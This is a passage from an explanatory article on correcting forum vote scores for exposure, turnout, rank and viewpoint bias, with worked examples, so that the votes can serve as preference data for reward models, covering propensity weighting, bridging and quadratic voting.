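Miller also suggests dividing positive ratings by page views, on the grounds that many people who find something mediocre won't bother to rate it. With net votes instead of positive ratings, this removes exposure from the earlier formula for the expected score and leaves

turnout × (2 × approval share − 1)

so the result still depends on how many viewers vote.

A score based on views should also count only the views of people who actually read the item. A commenter in *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula*, an online discussion of Miller's method, proposes counting upvotes per actual reader. To identify those readers, the site would have to check or guess each user's screen size and how far down the page they scrolled.

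When a developer has no view count for each item, it may be enough to know how often people look at each position on the page. Search engines use this approach for clicks. A result without a click may have been irrelevant or simply unseen, and, as *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation* (2018) explains, the data don't reveal which. The solution is inverse propensity weighting, which uses only the clicks and divides each one by the chance that the user saw the result. For votes, this becomes

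corrected score = sum of (vote / chance that a visitor saw the item)

where an upvote is +1, a downvote is −1, and the chance depends on the item's position at the time of the vote.

Suppose 1,000 people open a page with two answers, and 80% see the top answer while 20% scroll down to the bottom one. Of those who see each answer, 10% vote on it.

| | Top answer | Bottom answer |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 800 | 200 |
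| Upvotes and downvotes | 56 and 24 | 18 and 2 |
| Net score | +32 | +16 |
| Corrected score | 32 / 0.8 = 40 | 16 / 0.2 = 80 |

The corrected scores are what we would expect if all 1,000 visitors had seen both answers, and they reverse the order. But they are uncertain, especially the bottom answer's. Each vote on that answer now counts five times, so its score has a standard deviation of about 22 points, compared with 11 for the top answer.

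Suppose the top answer is a joke and 30% of its viewers vote, with the same approval share of 70%. It gets 168 upvotes and 72 downvotes, for a net score of +96 and a corrected score of 120. It again beats the bottom answer, even though that answer's approval share is 90%. Net votes per view give the same order, with 12 points per 100 views for the joke and 8 for the bottom answer, because both methods correct for exposure but not for the share of viewers who vote.

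*Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) applies the same weighting to ratings that people choose to give, dividing each by the chance that the person would rate that item. In principle, this could correct for turnout too. Suppose 100 people like a post and 100 dislike it, but 10% of the first group vote and only 2% of the second. The post gets 10 upvotes and 2 downvotes. Dividing by 0.10 and 0.02 recovers the even split, but you can't work out those percentages from the vote totals.

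Some people may also have no chance of voting. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, point out that the usual proof of the method assumes that the model of clicks is correct, that the chances are known and that none of them is zero. Weighting can't recover the opinions of the ninety people in the earlier example who disliked post Y too mildly to vote, because they cast no votes to weight.

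### Correcting for the influence of rank and earlier votes

A high position can also change which way people vote. Vardasbi and colleagues study this in search results, where users are more likely to think a result is relevant if it ranks near the top. They call this trust bias and prove that inverse propensity weighting can't remove it except in trivial cases.

Suppose every reader looks at both the top and bottom positions and upvotes any answer they find useful. Also suppose that readers who find an answer useless upvote it anyway 40% of the time if it is at the top and 10% if it is at the bottom.

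| | Upvotes at the top | Upvotes at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to half of readers | 70% | 55% |
| Useful to nobody | 40% | 10% |

To cancel the advantage of the top position, a developer would have to divide the first answer's upvotes by about 1.3 and the second answer's by 4. No single weight works for both, and choosing a separate weight for each answer would require knowing in advance how useful it was. Vardasbi and colleagues instead subtract before dividing. If we subtract 40 percentage points from each figure for the top position and divide by 0.6, we get the true values, 50% and 0%. For the bottom position, we subtract 10 percentage points and divide by 0.9. A developer would need these numbers for every position, which is much more than forums publish.

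Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, apply a similar idea to Stack Exchange. Their model uses the order in which votes arrived, and assumes that the chance that a vote is an upvote is

logistic(q + λR + νL + β/(1 + D))

where q is the answer's quality, R is the share of earlier votes that were positive, L is the answer's relative length and D is its position, counting from 1 at the top. After fitting the model, they estimate how often each answer would get an upvote if position and earlier votes gave no answer an advantage. An upvote counts for slightly more if the answer was lower on the page, and a vote against the current majority counts for more than one that follows it.

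Liu and colleagues had no direct measure of quality, so they used GPT-4o's ratings of how helpful each answer was. The adjusted ranking matched these ratings better than the net score did in about 81% of 120 Stack Exchange communities, but the improvement was small. In the eight communities they report in detail, their rank correlations imply that the net score put roughly 53–59% of answer pairs in GPT-4o's order, compared with 57–63% for the adjusted ranking. The scores may also have influenced GPT-4o's ratings indirectly, because it read comments on each answer from users who could see the scores. The model behind the adjusted ranking leaves out people who read an answer without voting, because no record of them exists.

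Cura, a system by He and colleagues, estimates those missing votes. A community chooses a group of members, and the system estimates what share of them would upvote a post. If the group includes everyone, it estimates the approval share if every member saw the post and voted. This is the most direct attempt to correct for turnout using votes alone, but it needs individual voting records and has little data on people who never vote.

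### Asking people who didn't choose to vote

A developer can avoid the problem by assigning items to people at random, hiding the scores, and asking everyone for an answer. If we asked all 100 viewers in the earlier example whether they liked each post, X would get 100% and Y would get 10%, although Y had the higher net score. A random sample of 100 people from a larger population would typically come within 10 percentage points of the true share. The method works only if the people assigned answer and resemble the people whose preferences matter.

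The drawback is the number of judgments needed, since even three for each of the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs used in WorldPM would total 45 million. Research on recommender systems has a similar shortage of ratings for items assigned at random. *TDR-CL* (2022) describes two standard datasets that contain both these ratings and ratings of items that users chose to rate. In one, 290 people gave 6,960 ratings to coats they had chosen to rate and 4,640 to coats assigned at random. The other has 311,704 ratings of songs that users chose to rate and 54,000 of songs assigned at random.

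A small random sample can still make a large biased one more useful. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use the random ratings to correct a model of which ratings are missing, then use the corrected model when training on the larger dataset. A forum could do something similar by asking a few randomly chosen readers about a few randomly chosen answers and checking how turnout varies with opinion.

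When raters disagree on a matter of taste, Resnick and colleagues recommend using individual labels rather than the majority label. They recommend the same for questions with a right answer if missing something obvious is worse than missing something borderline. If a developer can find out the right answer, for example by running the code in a programming answer, they should use that instead of a poll.

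Assigned raters can also compare two items directly, as players of the Reddit image game did. Their choices estimate the share of people who prefer one item to the other, which is what a preference pair is meant to represent. But comparing every pair among ten answers takes 45 comparisons. The developer still has to choose between following the majority's choice in each pair, which can form a cycle, and using the Borda ranking that Bradley–Terry training produces.

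### Separating quality from agreement

LessWrong, a discussion forum, lets users vote on whether they want to see more comments like a given one and, separately, on whether they agree with it. Agreement votes don't affect the order of comments or the author's reputation.

Separate votes for quality and agreement would remove the ambiguity that upvotes had on r/unpopularopinion. A developer could train a reward model on the quality votes and ignore the agreement votes, which might make the model less likely to favor a community's opinions. But the developer would still have to trust voters to judge quality separately from agreement, and some users say their two votes would nearly always go the same way. Each total also has the same problems with exposure and turnout as any other net score.

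LessWrong also allows strong votes, which count for more when the voter has a higher reputation. The Effective Altruism Forum uses the same system, and a commenter there points out in the discussion *overall karma vs agreement karma* that a higher agreement total therefore doesn't mean that more people agree. If a veteran's strong vote counts for 8 points and a newcomer's for 2, one veteran outweighs three newcomers. The extra points partly measure status, so they are a poor guide to how strongly voters feel.

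### Paying for stronger votes

Quadratic voting is a more careful attempt to measure intensity. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) describes it as giving each voter a pool of tokens to spend on the candidates or issues they care about. Casting v votes on the same issue takes v² tokens, so each extra vote takes more tokens than the last.

The square makes people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose a voter gains u if their side wins, and each vote raises the chance of winning by p. Another vote is then worth pu to them, and it costs about 2v tokens. If they measure the gain in tokens, they should keep buying until the two are equal, at

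v = pu/2

Someone who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites a proof by Lalley and Weyl that, when everyone agrees on p, the quadratic rule is the only pricing rule of its kind that maximizes total benefit.

In the earlier example, six programmers saved five minutes more with answer A than with B, and four saved an hour more with B than with A. Suppose each programmer buys one vote for every five minutes at stake. Each of the six buys 1 vote for 1 token, and each of the four buys 12 votes for 144 tokens. B wins by 48 votes to 6, the same ratio as the total time at stake, 240 minutes to 30.

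The argument is weaker on a forum, where one more vote almost never decides anything, so p is close to zero. Someone with 12 accounts could also buy one vote from each, spending 12 tokens instead of 144. Quadratic voting also doesn't help an answer that few people have seen, and it doesn't include the opinions of people who don't take part.

A simpler way to record intensity is to ask people comparing two answers whether their preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that this is often easier than giving an exact value, and that many preference datasets already include these labels. Six of the ten programmers would report a weak preference for A, and the other four would report a strong preference for B. The developer still has to decide how much more a strong preference should count. B wins if a strong preference counts more than 1.5 times as much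 as a weak one.

### Rewarding approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X (formerly Twitter), lets users propose notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other users rate the notes, and X publishes those that people with different viewpoints find helpful, an approach known as bridging.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the paper that introduced the algorithm, predict the rating that user u gives note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

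predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and i_u is how lenient the user is. f_u and f_n are the positions of the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's score is i_n, its helpfulness after accounting for everything else. The algorithm estimates the viewpoints from the ratings, without data on anyone's politics.

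Recommender systems use similar models to predict which films a person will like, as *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains. They rely on the match between the user's taste and the film, whereas Community Notes estimates the match between user and note so that it can remove its effect from the note's score.

The algorithm chooses the numbers that make this total as small as possible, summed over all ratings, users and notes:

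(rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15(μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03(f_u² + f_n²)

The penalty on i_n is five times the penalty on f_n, so the algorithm attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that a note that divides people by viewpoint gets a large f_n and a small i_n, while a note that both sides like gets a small f_n and a large i_n. In the original system, a note counted as helpful if i_n was at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it was −0.08 or lower.

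Suppose 100 raters judge two notes, with 90 raters at +1 on the viewpoint scale and 10 at −1. All 90 rate the first note helpful and all 10 rate it unhelpful. The second note gets helpful ratings from 70% of each group. To keep the arithmetic simple, we leave out the penalties, treat all raters as equally lenient and set μ at 0.3.

| | Net score | Approval share | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note | +80 | 90% | 0.2 |
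| Second note | +40 | 70% | 0.4 |

The first note's predicted ratings are 1 for one side and 0 for the other. Their midpoint is 0.5, 0.2 above μ. The midpoint would still be 0.5 if each side had 50 raters, so bridging corrects for one side turning out more than the other. It doesn't correct for which people on a side turn out, because the ten raters at −1 may not be typical of people who share their viewpoint.

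### How well bridging works

Wojcik and colleagues compared bridging with an earlier rule that chose notes with an approval share of at least 84%. In a survey of Twitter users, people who saw a note chosen by the earlier rule were 22% less likely than people who saw no note to agree with the misleading post. People who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree. Democrats rated the bridging notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler rules, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful.

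The 41% may be somewhat too high, because the researchers also used this survey to choose among several algorithms. A later survey found a 26% reduction, though it used different notes and didn't include the earlier rule. In a live test, users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the posts. The test compared showing notes with showing none, so it doesn't show that bridging chose better notes than another rule would have.

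Exposure still affects the result. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works like starting each note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. If k real ratings exceed what leniency and viewpoint predict by an average of m, then

i_n = m × k/(k + 8.97)

A note with an average rating of 0.6 needs 18 ratings for its score, i_n, to reach 0.40, while one with an average of 0.5 needs 36. A mildly favorable rating can lower a note's score. If a note has 36 ratings averaging 0.5 and then gets one of 0.3, i_n falls from just above 0.40 to just below it.

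X publishes only about 9% of notes, and Meta, which uses a similar system, has reported publishing 6%. X sometimes shows notes to randomly selected users, and about 91% of these users' ratings of published notes were "helpful", excluding intermediate ratings.

Laprevotte proposes also publishing any note whose evidence is at least as strong, on each of eight measures, as that of at least five published notes, with some further safeguards. In a test on past data, this added 39% more notes. Random raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system chose. But the rule can't rank two notes when each is stronger on a different measure, so it is better suited to deciding what to publish than to labeling preference pairs.

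To use bridging for a reward model, a developer would need each person's votes on many items, which Reddit and Stack Exchange don't publish. X's model also places everyone on a single scale, which may not capture how people disagree about programming style. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses one dimension to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow.

Bridging could also give a low score to an answer that saves an hour for people with an older setup but does nothing for everyone else, if programmers with old and new setups consistently voted differently. A low score for something only one group finds useful may be right for a public note on a political post, but a chatbot usually answers one person, who may have the older setup.

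### Predicting a range of scores

A reward model can keep some of the disagreement if it predicts a distribution of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. Training adjusts the distributions to fit the preference labels.

Suppose the model gives one response an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and another an average of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An ordinary reward model would keep only the averages and score the first response higher. A cautious developer could subtract the standard deviation from the average, giving −2 and 0.6, and choose the second. The correct ranking depends on how much caution the developer decides to apply.

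Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters judged how helpful a response was and others judged whether it avoided harm. The model wasn't given information about which instructions each rater had followed, but it identified cases where the two goals conflicted. For prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards, choosing cautiously made the model much less likely to prefer harmful responses.

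Vote-based pairs don't suit this method well, because a single label per pair doesn't record how the voters split. A model trained on such labels could greatly underestimate how much voters disagreed. Random differences in exposure would push the estimate up, because the model would count them as disagreement. A developer with upvote and downvote totals could preserve the split by training the model to predict the share of votes that are upvotes instead.

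### The case for keeping the net score

The net score is public, easy to calculate and available for millions of answers. Many of the alternatives need view counts, voting histories or new judgments that an outside developer may not be able to get.

When scores are very far apart, their order is usually right, as it was in nearly 90% of such pairs in the Reddit image game. Stoddard also found evidence in favor of the net score, which correlated strongly with estimated quality (from 0.54 on r/worldnews to 0.80 on Hacker News). However, on all five Reddit forums he studied, estimated views correlated more closely with quality than the score did. He also had to leave out items that got almost no attention, including about 3,500 of the 5,000 Hacker News stories submitted during the study.

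A correction can also make things worse if its assumptions are wrong. In the example of the two answers on one page, the bottom answer's corrected score was 80, given that 20% of visitors saw it. If the developer had wrongly guessed 10%, the score would have been 160. When the answers probably had similar exposure, the uncorrected net score may well be safer than a correction based on a guess.

These are good reasons to use net scores for a large first stage of training, keeping mainly pairs with very different ranks, and to spend money on direct comparisons where scores are close.

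### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules assuming that the developer has the data each one needs and that new viewers would share earlier viewers' tastes. The last column shows what a difference between two items' scores means.

| Rule | Ignores exposure? | Ignores who turned out? | One consistent ranking? | Do differences have a meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | No | No | Yes | Only as a number of votes |
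| Approval share | Yes, apart from chance | No | Yes | Yes, percentage points of approval among voters |
| Wilson lower bound | No, more votes raise it | No | Yes | No, it mixes approval with certainty |
| Net votes per view | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, net votes per viewer |
| Inverse propensity weighting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, net votes if everyone had seen both |
| Assigned raters | Yes | Yes, if they all answer | Yes | Yes, percentage points of approval among people asked |
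| Pairwise choices, by majority | Yes | Yes, if they all answer | No, cycles are possible | No scores, but each pair has a margin of victory |
| Pairwise choices, Bradley–Terry | Yes | Yes, if they all answer | Yes, the Borda ranking | Yes, the odds of choosing A over B, if the model fits |
| Separate quality and agreement votes | No | No | One for each kind of vote | Only as weighted votes |
| Quadratic voting | No | No | Yes | In theory, total strength of preference |
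| Bridging | Partly, a note needs enough ratings | Between viewpoints, but not within them | Yes | Roughly, helpfulness after removing viewpoint |
| Reward model that predicts a distribution | Only if its labels do | Only if its labels do | Only after choosing how cautious to be | Yes, the chance that A beats B, if the model fits |
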